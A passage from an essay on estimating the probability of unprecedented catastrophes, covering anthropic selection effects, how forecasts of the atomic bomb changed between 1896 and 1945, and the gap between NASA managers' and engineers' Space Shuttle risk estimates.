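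Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may fail to think of causes that aren't listed. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a faulty starter under "battery", for instance. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The explanation matters because asking people to think of more causes helps only if they had forgotten some, and clearer categories help only if they were putting causes in the wrong place.

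People in all these experiments were estimating from a list of causes, so the results show a weakness of the inside view. Counting past failures avoids the problem, as with Kahneman's textbook. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled, although engineers did not usually calculate a probability of failure for new dams. An engineer who examines one dam and finds nothing wrong would do well to start from 1 in 300. For a technology without a comparable record, forecasters have to use lists of causes, and they are likely to underestimate the probability of failure from causes not on the list.

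### Catastrophes that leave nobody to count them

A longer record would eventually include a flood or a dam failure, but never human extinction, because everyone who looks at the past finds that humanity has survived so far, whatever the risk was. This distortion of the record is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate the frequency of the largest asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and stellar explosions because observers are less likely to appear on planets where these have happened. Its simplest model uses two numbers, the chance of a catastrophe (P) and the chance that observers still appear after it (Q). Suppose 1,000 planets could produce intelligent life and half of them suffer an enormous eruption (P = 0.5). Observers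 later appear on all 500 planets that escaped but on only 50 of the others (Q = 0.1). Of the 550 planets with observers, 50, or 9.1%, have an eruption in their past. Observers who took 9.1% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate the true chance, 50%, by a factor of 5.5.

Suppose a catastrophe strikes a planet with probability P and leaves survivors with probability Q. The share of inhabited planets with the catastrophe in their past is then PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If Q is close to zero, so is this share, even when P is large. If Q is close to 1, the share is close to P and the record is only slightly distorted. Life may also have had time to recover from older catastrophes, so the events most likely to be missing from the record are severe and recent. Ćirković and colleagues call this gap in the record the "anthropic shadow".

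Some evidence about rare events doesn't depend on observers having survived them. An asteroid that hits the Moon kills nobody on Earth, so lunar craters can help to show how often large asteroids come near the Earth. In 2005, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy whole planets. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, before a catastrophe reached them. Because the Earth formed fairly late, Tegmark and Bostrom put the rate below about one in a billion years, assuming that humans are typical observers.

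In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's survival so far to estimate how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be. If that risk were 1 in 87,000 each year, humanity would have had about a 10% chance of surviving 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. They concluded that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting the roughly two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed lowers the 1 in 87,000 bound to 1 in 870,000.

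Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors argue that selection effects are unlikely to change these bounds much. They also point out that the bounds agree with the extinction rates of other mammals, which is a useful comparison because people can observe the extinction of other species. The bounds do not cover newer dangers such as nuclear war or engineered diseases.

### Whether survival counts as evidence

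Suppose a civilization's chance of extinction per century is either 50% or 1%, and the two seem equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving ten centuries is about 0.1% at the higher rate and 90.4% at the lower. If survival is ordinary evidence, the odds after ten centuries are more than 900 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. If survival isn't evidence, because nobody could have observed their own extinction, the odds are still even.

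An example from the philosopher John Leslie suggests that survival does count as evidence. A prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow does not bias estimates in the way survivorship bias does. An investor who studies only the funds that are open today will overestimate how safe funds are, because of survivorship bias: the funds that failed are missing from the list. An investor who chose a fund ten years ago and finds it still open has not made this mistake, and the fund's survival is some evidence that it was sound. Critics of the anthropic shadow think humanity is in the second investor's position.

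Suppose observers on one of the planets find no eruption in its past and want to know whether the chance of one was 50% or 1%. If the fact that they exist counts as evidence, their finding favours the lower figure by 0.99 to 0.5, as an ordinary record would, and they need no correction. If they take their existence for granted and ask only what observers would find, the ratio is 0.999 to 0.909, and their clean record is almost no evidence either way. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as evidence, and philosophers have not settled the question.

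This dispute matters most for dangers older than the people assessing them. Most people assessing a technology that is a few years old were alive before it existed. They could have written down a probability of catastrophe at the start, and can revise it as Leslie's prisoner would. Most accidents with a new technology also wouldn't kill everyone, so there would usually be witnesses.

Losing the evidence from a few years also matters little, because so short a record contains little information. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in a technology's first year and uses one virtual success. Five years without a catastrophe lower the estimate only to 1 in 1,005. If selection effects made those years worthless as evidence, the estimate would return to 1 in 1,000. Ordinary sampling is a much larger problem. A catastrophe with a 1% annual chance would be absent from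 95% of five-year records even if everyone survived to report it.

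## What could be known about atomic weapons before 1945

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Twelve years later an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. People often cite his remark as evidence that experts underestimate the probability of events that have never happened. Whether it shows this depends on what physicists knew in 1933 and what probability that knowledge supported. Almost all their forecasts were about whether anyone could release atomic energy on a large scale, not about the harm it would do.

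### Energy without a trigger, 1902 to 1932

Henri Becquerel discovered in 1896 that uranium gives off radiation, and within a few years physicists knew that radioactive atoms release far more energy than any chemical reaction. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the Earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator. That year his former collaborator Ernest Rutherford joked that the right detonator could turn the planet into helium. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986), a history of what scientists expected from atomic energy, collects these and many later forecasts.

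Nobody knew how to release the energy in radioactive atoms quickly. Each radioactive element decays at its own rate, and every attempt to change that rate had failed. Soddy also pointed out that a radioactive atom does not set off its neighbours when it breaks up, whereas a molecule of a chemical explosive does. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), people learn to control the rate of decay, and atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. Rutherford told an American audience that year that controlling the rate "does not at present seem at all promising".

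Scientists disagreed widely about when atomic energy would be mastered. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would certainly master it, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century. J. B. S. Haldane, who later proposed the prior that gives half its weight to impossibility, expected it to come after travel to the Moon, but the atomic bomb came 24 years before the first Moon landing. The American physicist Robert Millikan thought that atomic energy would never be released on a dangerous scale. He argued that only the heaviest elements release energy when they break up, and that they make up less than 1% of all matter. As Badash and colleagues point out, 1% of the Earth's crust is still an enormous amount, and Millikan had left out the energy that light elements release when they combine.

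Suppose someone had asked in 1914 for the chance of an atomic bomb by the end of 1945. For an ambitious technology that scientists are trying to build, Davidson's cautious figure was a 1/300 chance of success in the first year. If the count starts in 1896, that gives about 9% for the 31 years after 1914. But scientists in 1914 were studying the atom, not trying to build anything with it, so a fair answer would have been lower, perhaps 1% to 5%.

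### The argument from an ancient planet

In January 1922 Rutherford told his friend Arthur Smithells, a chemist, not to worry about atomic disintegration, and said that he himself slept soundly at night. If disintegration were feasible, he wrote, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet".

This inference rests on a count of zero over a very large exposure. It is a good argument against the fear Rutherford joked about in 1903, that an atomic explosion could spread through ordinary matter. If one could spread through rock or water, lightning, volcanoes or natural radioactivity would have had countless chances to start it. Applying the continuous-time rule to a billion years without such an explosion gives about a 1 in 10 million chance of one in the next century. An explosion large enough to destroy the planet would have left nobody to notice it, but smaller ones would have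 left traces.

The same record provides no evidence about whether a device that nature never assembles is possible. The Earth's history would contain no atomic explosions if a bomb were impossible, but it would also contain none if a bomb were possible and needed purified material that someone had to bring together in a fraction of a second. Like Hume's Indian prince, Rutherford had a long record that included no cases under the relevant conditions.

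Rutherford was also wrong about the record, because a large release of atomic energy had already happened on Earth, though no one in 1922 knew how to look for it. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had worked as natural nuclear reactors about two billion years ago. Uranium-235, the type of uranium that splits most easily, decays faster than the rest, so it then made up more than 3% of natural uranium, compared with 0.7% now. Groundwater seeping through the ore slowed the neutrons enough to keep the reaction going, on and off, for hundreds of thousands of years.

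The reactors at Oklo, however, produced only gentle heat and stopped whenever the water boiled away. A uranium bomb needs much purer uranium-235, and geological processes cannot separate it or slam two pieces of it together. The absence of natural bombs therefore reflects zero exposure, whereas natural reactors had real exposure and a true count above zero.

Otto Frisch, one of the two physicists who first explained how uranium splits, used a narrower version of Rutherford's argument in 1939. When a colleague suggested that the splitting might spread from atom to atom, Frisch answered that there would then be no uranium deposits left to mine. His argument was better than Rutherford's because it concerned the right element. It showed that uranium ore does not explode where it lies, but people can arrange uranium in ways that an ore body does not. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay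 from If Anyone Builds It about scientists who doubted the bomb, makes the same reply to anyone who defends them by pointing out that the Earth had never exploded.

### What Rutherford said in 1933

In 1932, two advances at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge raised hopes for atomic energy, and one newspaper predicted the end of tiresome manual labour. James Chadwick discovered the neutron, a particle with no electric charge that can enter a nucleus without being pushed away. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton built a machine that fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei.

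Reports differ on what Rutherford said at the British Association's meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *The Times*, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported that he called proton beams "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" before dismissing anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms. The *New York Times* limited the dismissal to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". *Nature*'s *Atomic Transmutation* (1933) left out both the proton beams and this qualification, and reported that such hopes were "the merest moonshine". Two days after the speech, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's *Ashburton Guardian*, reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. According to the quotation collection *Ernest Rutherford*, a Canadian newspaper reported the next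 month that he had also said the knowledge might be useful some day, though there was no sign of it yet.

The American wording correctly describes what physicists could do in 1933 and is barely a forecast. The wording in *The Times* goes further, but the calculation behind it was also correct. Rutherford gave the numbers in a 1936 lecture. A proton accelerated through a million volts released about 17 times its own energy if it split a lithium nucleus, but only about one in 100 million did so. The machine therefore used about six million times as much energy as it released.

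Several prominent scientists told the press that they agreed with Rutherford. Ernest Lawrence, who was building particle accelerators in California, was less sure and called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". Rutherford was right about that, because nobody has ever made a useful power source by firing protons at lithium more accurately. But his calculation could not cover a reaction that nobody had discovered.

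The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford understood this and deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a new weapon. There is some support for this in Rutherford's suggestion to Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, whom he took aside in about 1930, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. But Rutherford was just as dismissive in his private letter to Smithells. It seems more likely that he thought the chance was small but not zero. In the 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if only someone could find a way to produce them in quantity without using much energy, which physicists did in 1939.

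### Szilard's chain reaction, 1933 to 1938

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in London, read about Rutherford's speech and was annoyed by it. According to Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*, he was waiting at a traffic light when he thought of a way round the problem. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would release four, and so on in a nuclear chain reaction that needed no machine to drive it. Eighty doublings from a single neutron would involve about 10^24 atoms, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934 and told a colleague that if anyone found such a reaction, "one is all set".

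Szilard didn't know of any element that could sustain a neutron chain reaction, but he described the idea in a British patent application in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein examined the patent on his blog, Restricted Data, and found a good idea surrounded by mistakes. One of Szilard's schemes relied on pairs of neutrons that stick together. Carbon would absorb a pair and emit a single neutron, and beryllium would absorb the single neutron and emit a pair. Physicists had never observed such pairs, and the reaction would not have grown, because each step produced only one particle to continue the chain. In another scheme, beryllium absorbed one neutron and released two. This reaction would have grown, but it uses up energy instead of releasing it.

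Hargittai writes that Szilard imagined from the start that nuclei would split into smaller parts. Wellerstein disagrees, arguing that Szilard expected neutrons to make atoms radioactive and release a particle or two each time, and that, like nearly everyone else, he did not foresee that a nucleus could break in half. Wellerstein concludes that it would have been reasonable for an official or physicist to dismiss Szilard's patent in 1934 or 1935.

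According to Gene, a commenter who knew Szilard's patents well, Rutherford had suggested in 1920 that neutrons might come in heavier multiples, so this part of Szilard's patent was not the work of a crank. The beryllium reaction should have released energy according to the atomic masses published at the time, which other physicists had measured incorrectly. Szilard named uranium as one of three likely elements and wrote that if the material is thicker than a critical value, "I can produce an explosion". Gene added that the other physicists had not read the patent and doubted Szilard because they thought atomic energy was impossible.

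Wellerstein answered that this uses hindsight to pick out the correct parts of the patent. For example, Szilard had suspected uranium because it emits alpha particles, which doesn't indicate that an element can sustain a chain reaction. This reply is fair about uranium but not about beryllium. A forecast has to use the data available at the time, and the data published by 1934 gave Szilard at least one plausible candidate. Gene's last point also counts against the doubters, though not against assigning a low probability. The flaws in the patent could justify a low probability from a forecaster who knew about them, but most of the people who dismissed Szilard had other reasons.

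A forecaster in 1934 could have estimated the chance of an atomic bomb by the end of 1945 by breaking the problem into steps. Suppose there was a 20% chance that a suitable reaction existed, a 25% chance that someone would find it within about five years, a 50% chance that it would be fast enough for an explosion, and a 25% chance that a government would then build a bomb in time. Multiplying these gives 0.6%. Doubling each probability gives 10%. Nobody had a record from which to estimate any of the four numbers, so it is hard to call either answer unreasonable.

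Over the next four years, the evidence made atomic energy look less attainable. Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atom, said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Szilard, who believed in chain reactions more than anyone else, had hoped to produce one with beryllium or indium, but neither worked. In the last days of December 1938 he gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw his patent, a few days after two chemists in Berlin had found the reaction he needed.

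Physicists could have discovered fission earlier. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium in 1934 but thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that she offered no proof and had little influence. The low expectations of 1938 were therefore partly due to physicists misreading experiments they had been repeating for four years.

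### The 10 percent, 1939

The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element slightly more than half as heavy. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and her nephew Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission. They calculated that each split released about 200 million electronvolts, while the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electronvolts per molecule. Bohr struck his forehead and said "Oh, what fools we have been!" when Frisch told him.

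Opinions changed very fast. When Robert Oppenheimer heard the news of fission in California, he "proved" that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the electrical pulses from it on a colleague's screen. Within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons, and soon he was talking about bombs. Ord reports that Fermi, Oppenheimer and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris all thought of a chain reaction independently within about a week. In the previous six years, only Szilard and Landau are known to have thought of one based on neutrons.

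The reaction could spread only if each fission released more than one neutron on average, and nobody had measured how many it released. Around 1 February 1939 Szilard asked Fermi, by then in New York, to keep work on the subject secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Pressed for a number, he said 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent was not remote if "we may die of it".

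Badash and colleagues place Fermi's "Nuts!" after the discovery of fission. *If Anyone Builds It* presents it as his response to the idea Szilard had in 1933, and as an expert's gut feeling that happened to be wrong. The later date changes what the 10% referred to. In February 1939 Fermi was guessing the size of a number that his own laboratory could measure in a few weeks, whereas in 1933 he would have been guessing whether an unknown reaction existed. His guess may well have been too low, since theorists already expected some neutrons to escape, but one success after a forecast of 10% is weak evidence of that. Rabi said that a 10% chance of something so dangerous was a reason to act. He did not say that the estimate was too low, and his argument did not require it to be.

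In March 1939, Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to take secrecy seriously. That month and the next, teams in Paris and New York measured the average number of neutrons released per fission and got 3.5 and 2, respectively. The correct figure is about 2.5. A direct measurement can provide enough evidence to raise someone's confidence in a hypothesis from 10% to 90%, which arguments rarely do. The evidence has to be 81 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

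A chain reaction was still a long way from a bomb. In April George Thomson, a physicist in London, thought uranium had an even chance of working as a power source and a far smaller chance of working as an explosive. He recommended that the government look into it anyway.

### How much uranium, 1939 to 1945

Bohr realised in February 1939 that slow neutrons were splitting only the rare isotope uranium-235. It is chemically identical to the other 99.3% of natural uranium and only slightly lighter, so separating the two is extremely laborious. That April he told colleagues in Princeton that making a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country.

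The size of that effort depended on the critical mass, the smallest amount of material in which a chain reaction can sustain itself. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, who worked with Joliot-Curie, published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons if a layer of other material reflected neutrons back inside. Either amount was too heavy for any aeroplane to carry. In August Albert Einstein signed Szilard's letter to President Roosevelt, which warned of a bomb that a ship might carry into a port. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, did not think anyone could build one, and Britain nearly dropped the research after the war began.

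In early 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated the critical mass of nearly pure uranium-235 when the neutrons were not slowed down. They found that it was "not a matter of tons, but something like a pound or two", less than one ten-thousandth of Perrin's lower figure. Using fast neutrons also solved another problem, since a bomb based on slow neutrons would have blown itself apart before much of the uranium could split.

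Their estimate of a pound or two was also much too low. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 51 kilograms of uranium-235, and Ord says that its design would have worked with a little less than half as much, so the estimate was off by a factor of roughly 25 to 55. It was still accurate enough for the decision that depended on it, because an aeroplane could carry a bomb that needed one kilogram of uranium or 25, but not one that needed 13 tons.

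The British government set up the MAUD committee to check the work. Its report of July 1941 concluded that a bomb was practicable, but greatly underestimated the cost. Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that American officials around that time thought reactors were probably feasible and bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort. The chairman of the American committee filed the British report without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had answered, and persuaded influential people there to take it seriously. By late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research, was asking for a full production programme and gave it a very high chance of success.

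| Forecast | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in one bomb (MAUD, 1941) | 10 kg | about 51 kg |
| Explosive power (MAUD) | 3,600 tons of TNT | about 13,000 tons |
| Plant to make the uranium-235 (MAUD) | $20 million | at least $870 million |
| Running cost per bomb (MAUD) | $1.4 million | $97 million |
| Whole programme (Bush, late 1942) | $400 million | about $2 billion |
| First bombs (Bush) | end of 1944 or early 1945 | July 1945 |

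MAUD underestimated the amount of uranium a bomb would need about fivefold and the bomb's explosive power nearly fourfold. Its cost estimates were too low by factors of five to 70. Such optimism is common among planners, and Kahneman's textbook team showed it too. The low cost estimates may have helped the bomb get built, since a committee that knew the true cost in 1941 might have rejected the project.

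Bohr said that an atomic bomb could not be built without turning the United States into "one huge factory", and when he later saw the Manhattan Project he joked that he had been right. At its peak, the project employed about 125,000 people and used 0.4% of the country's economic output. Bohr was right that the problem was industrial, but he overestimated how much industry it needed.

The German physicists never changed their minds in the same way. Germany had an army office for nuclear research before the war began, but its scientists measured graphite wrongly, and Ord finds no sign that they considered a bomb based on fast neutrons. On 6 August 1945, ten of them were prisoners in an English country house, where British intelligence secretly recorded their conversations. When they heard about Hiroshima on the radio, Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, at first refused to believe that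 it was an atomic bomb. That evening he told Otto Hahn, another of the prisoners, that such a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. Within about a week he had redone the calculation and presented a far smaller and more accurate figure to the others in a lecture. He had no need of new measurements, but knowing that the bomb had to be small enough to drop from an aeroplane made him look for his mistake.

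The table below puts rough numbers on how the evidence changed. These are illustrative judgements, not forecasts recorded at the time. For February 1939, for example, Fermi's 10% chance of a chain reaction, multiplied by a 20% chance of turning one into a bomb within seven years, gives a 2% chance of a bomb in that time. Someone who put the chance of a chain reaction at 50% would get 10%.

| Date | What had just changed | Chance of an atomic bomb by the end of 1945 |
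|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Atoms hold vast energy, but nobody can release it | 1–5% |
| 1934 | The neutron, and the idea of a chain reaction | 0.6–10% |
| December 1938 | Beryllium and indium have failed | under 1% |
| February 1939 | Uranium splits | 2–10% |
| April 1939 | Each fission releases more than one neutron | 5–20% |
| Spring 1940 | The critical mass is kilograms, not tons | 20–40% |
| December 1942 | Full American funding, and a working reactor in Chicago | 70–90% |

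Most of the change happened in about 16 months, and three findings caused it.

### What the record alone would have said in 1933

The day after Rutherford's speech, a forecaster could have estimated the chance of an atomic bomb in the next 12 years with Sevilla and Erdil's rule, t/(T + t), where t is 12 and T is the number of years already passed without a bomb. The estimate depends almost entirely on the year in which the count begins. The last column uses a different method, which treats each year as a trial and sets the first year's probability at 1/300.

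| Start of the count | Years without a bomb | t/(T + t) | First-year probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded history | 5,000 | 0.24% | 0.23% |
| Discovery of radioactivity, 1896 | 37 | 24% | 3.4% |
| First artificial change of one element into another, 1919 | 14 | 46% | 3.7% |
| Discovery of the neutron, 1932 | 1 | 92% | 3.8% |

In 1933 it was much less clear that 1932 was the right date to choose than it is now, when we know that the bomb depended on neutrons. The neutron was one of two great discoveries of 1932, and newspapers were more excited about the other, the proton accelerator, which turned out to be useless as a source of power. *Atomic Transmutation*, the report that contained the "moonshine" remark, did call the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research", but this was a prediction about research. A forecaster who chose 1932 because of the accelerator would also have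 got 92%, but for the wrong reason.

The rule also has to be tested on cases where the predicted technology did not arrive. A forecaster in 1897 who counted from the discovery of radioactivity a year earlier would have put the chance of an atomic bomb by 1933 at 97%. Oliphant, Paul Harteck and Rutherford achieved nuclear fusion, in which light nuclei combine, in the laboratory in 1934. A forecaster counting from then would have put the chance of a fusion power station by 1947 at 92% in 1935, but none existed by 1947 or for decades afterwards. Counting from the latest breakthrough always produces a high probability, and there is nearly always a recent breakthrough.

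Without hindsight, a forecaster could have rejected only the 5,000-year count. Nobody before 1896 knew that atoms held any energy to release, so there were no attempts and no chance of success before then. For the same reason, starting the count in 1896 was defensible in 1933. But no start date available in 1933 was right, because building a bomb required knowledge of fission, which nobody had until the end of 1938. The true exposure in 1933 was still zero. The formula assumes that exposure has already begun and that the rate of risk is constant. It cannot represent a technology that still depends on one discovery, and if a forecaster sets T to zero, it gives a probability of 100%.

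With the lower first-year probability, the estimate is between 3% and 4% whichever of 1896, 1919 and 1932 is used. That is within the range found by multiplying the probabilities of the four steps. The agreement is partly luck, because 1/300 comes from Davidson's collection of other technologies and the step probabilities were guesses. Still, someone in 1933 could have reached a figure of a few percent by either method, without foreseeing fission or calling atomic energy impossible.

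### What one bomb can show

The case is weaker evidence against base rates than it seems, because most of the doubters took the inside view instead. In 1933 Rutherford compared a machine's energy input with its output. In 1939 Bohr considered how hard it is to separate two kinds of uranium, and Perrin calculated how fast neutrons escape from a sphere. They examined the known ways of releasing atomic energy and gave too little weight to unknown ones, a mistake like that of the people who judged an incomplete fault tree. Badash and colleagues point out that the optimists did the same. They expected better versions of existing methods, and nobody predicted fission. The arguments that did rest on the record, Rutherford's letter to Smithells and Frisch's remark about uranium deposits, went wrong because they counted years in which the event could not have happened. A count from 1896 would have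 given a probability of 24%, much more than most physicists of 1933 would have accepted.

The doubters also recognized how much harm atomic energy could do. Pierre Curie warned in his Nobel lecture in 1905 that radium could be dangerous in criminal hands. Haldane, who thought atomic energy was further off than travel to the Moon, believed that only divine intervention could save humanity from annihilation if people ever learned to use it. If anything, these writers overstated what the first bombs would do. The forecasts that failed were about whether and when the bomb would exist.

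Szilard's foresight was real but conditional. MIRI's *New report*, a summary of research by Katja Grace, credits him with predicting that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any other, and that such a bomb could matter in the conflict with Germany. It also finds that his patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. The idea gave him a list of things to look for. When he heard about fission, he knew at once that the key question was how many neutrons it released, and he set up an experiment to count them. He could have done this even if he had thought the chance of ever needing the list was 5%.

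The atomic bomb can't show whether experts in general underestimate the chance of such inventions, because it was picked as an example after it had worked. Suppose one theory is that events experts give a 3% chance happen 3% of the time, and another is that they happen 15% of the time. A critic considers the two theories equally likely. If the critic picks one such forecast at random and the event happens, the probability of the second theory rises from 50% to 83%, because that theory made the result five times as likely. If the critic instead looks for a dismissed technology that later worked, the search would find one under either theory, so the probability stays at 50%. Rutherford's remark is famous because of Hiroshima. If fission had released fewer than one neutron on average, he would have said the same thing on the same evidence, and hardly anyone would remember it.

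A fair test would start from a list of everything that some scientist of the time thought possible and others dismissed. The list would include the chain reaction, an American chemist's suggestion in 1900 that discs of radium might light bicycles, a newspaper claim from about 1903 that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world, and a Berlin physicist's plan in 1933 to smash atoms with lightning collected on a Swiss mountain.

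## Accidents and false alarms in other new technologies

The Space Shuttle allows a more direct test than the atomic bomb, because people at NASA estimated the probability of disaster and then flew the vehicle 135 times. By January 1986 it had made 24 flights without losing a crew. For the next flight, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 26 chance of a loss, or 3.8%, and Jeffreys's formula gives 2.0%. NASA's managers put the chance at 1 in 100,000. On 28 January the shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

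### The Space Shuttle and other rockets

NASA managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers who worked on the vehicle gave figures near 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

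Twenty-four flights without a loss were too few to support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, the managers would have needed about 300,000 such flights to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below that. At the same confidence level, 24 flights rule out only risks above 11.7%.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's boosters, and found that 121 had failed. Many of the failures were on early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubles these risks. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed flight the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could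 not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes an earlier case in which NASA disregarded the boosters' failure record. A study of the danger of launching a spacecraft that carried plutonium found that boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, and called this engineering judgment.

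The table shows how many losses each estimate implies for the first 25 flights.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Losses expected in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00025 |
| Engineers | about 1 in 100 | 0.25 |
| Booster record, with special care | 1 in 50 | 0.5 |
| Booster record, mature rockets | 1 in 25 | 1.0 |
| Jeffreys's formula | 50%, falling to 2.0% | 1.9 |
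| Laplace's rule | 50%, falling to 3.8% | 2.9 |

One loss in 25 flights is compatible with any constant risk between about 0.1% and 20% per flight, so it can't show whether the engineers' estimate or the booster record was closer to the true risk. It is strong evidence against the managers' estimate, though. Both formulas overestimated the risk of the earliest flights, and the first five flights account for half of the losses that Laplace's formula predicts. By the 25th flight, however, both gave far better estimates than the official figure. Over the whole programme, the shuttle had two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

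NASA later estimated the risk at each stage, using a detailed model and 30 years of flight experience. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the published estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12. If the newspaper's figures are right, the shuttle had only about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, and even Laplace's 3.8% was too low for the 25th. But the people who built the model knew about both accidents, and its figures imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights. Only one shuttle was lost in those flights, so the true risk may have been somewhat lower.

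*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk barely fell over those 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps after *Challenger* and after the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. So safe flights lowered Laplace's estimate while the actual risk stayed about the same. The rule is supposed to work this way when the true risk is constant and unknown, so a falling estimate doesn't show that anyone has made the machine safer.

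Unknown dangers explain only a small part of the managers' error. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the risk just before the *Challenger* flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. If the true risk was 1 in 10, such an assessment would have given about 1 in 50. The managers' figure was 2,000 times lower than that, although the booster record and the engineers' judgment were available.

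The run of safe flights did mislead people in another way. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. On one flight, the erosion went a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. Officials treated each safe landing with damaged seals as a reason to fly again. They could have counted the flights with damage instead of the losses, of which there were none.

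NASA had earlier made the opposite error with Apollo. Jones reports that an agency analysis gave the programme less than a 5% chance of success. A fire on the ground killed three astronauts in 1967, but Apollo then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts and lost nobody in space. NASA's administrator had stopped the risk analysis for fear that its numbers "could do irreparable harm", and Jones blames this decision for the dangers in the shuttle's design. The pessimism may have helped Apollo succeed by making people take more care. But a risk estimate based on the details of one machine can be far too high as well as far too low.

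Other rockets provide a larger sample. Worldwide, 390 of 4,378 launches failed between 1957 and 1999, or about 9%. New designs did much worse. The American Thor failed in five of its ten launches in its first year. Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves to the failure rates of several rockets and found that the rate halved about every 40 flights as engineers fixed the faults. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, say that new rockets have failed significantly more often in early flights than risk assessments predicted, because the assessments usually describe a mature vehicle. A forecaster who applied the 9% average to a new rocket's first flight would make a similar mistake, and could avoid it by using a base rate from the first flights of earlier rockets.

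### Nuclear reactors

In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, used fault trees to estimate that American power reactors would have one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

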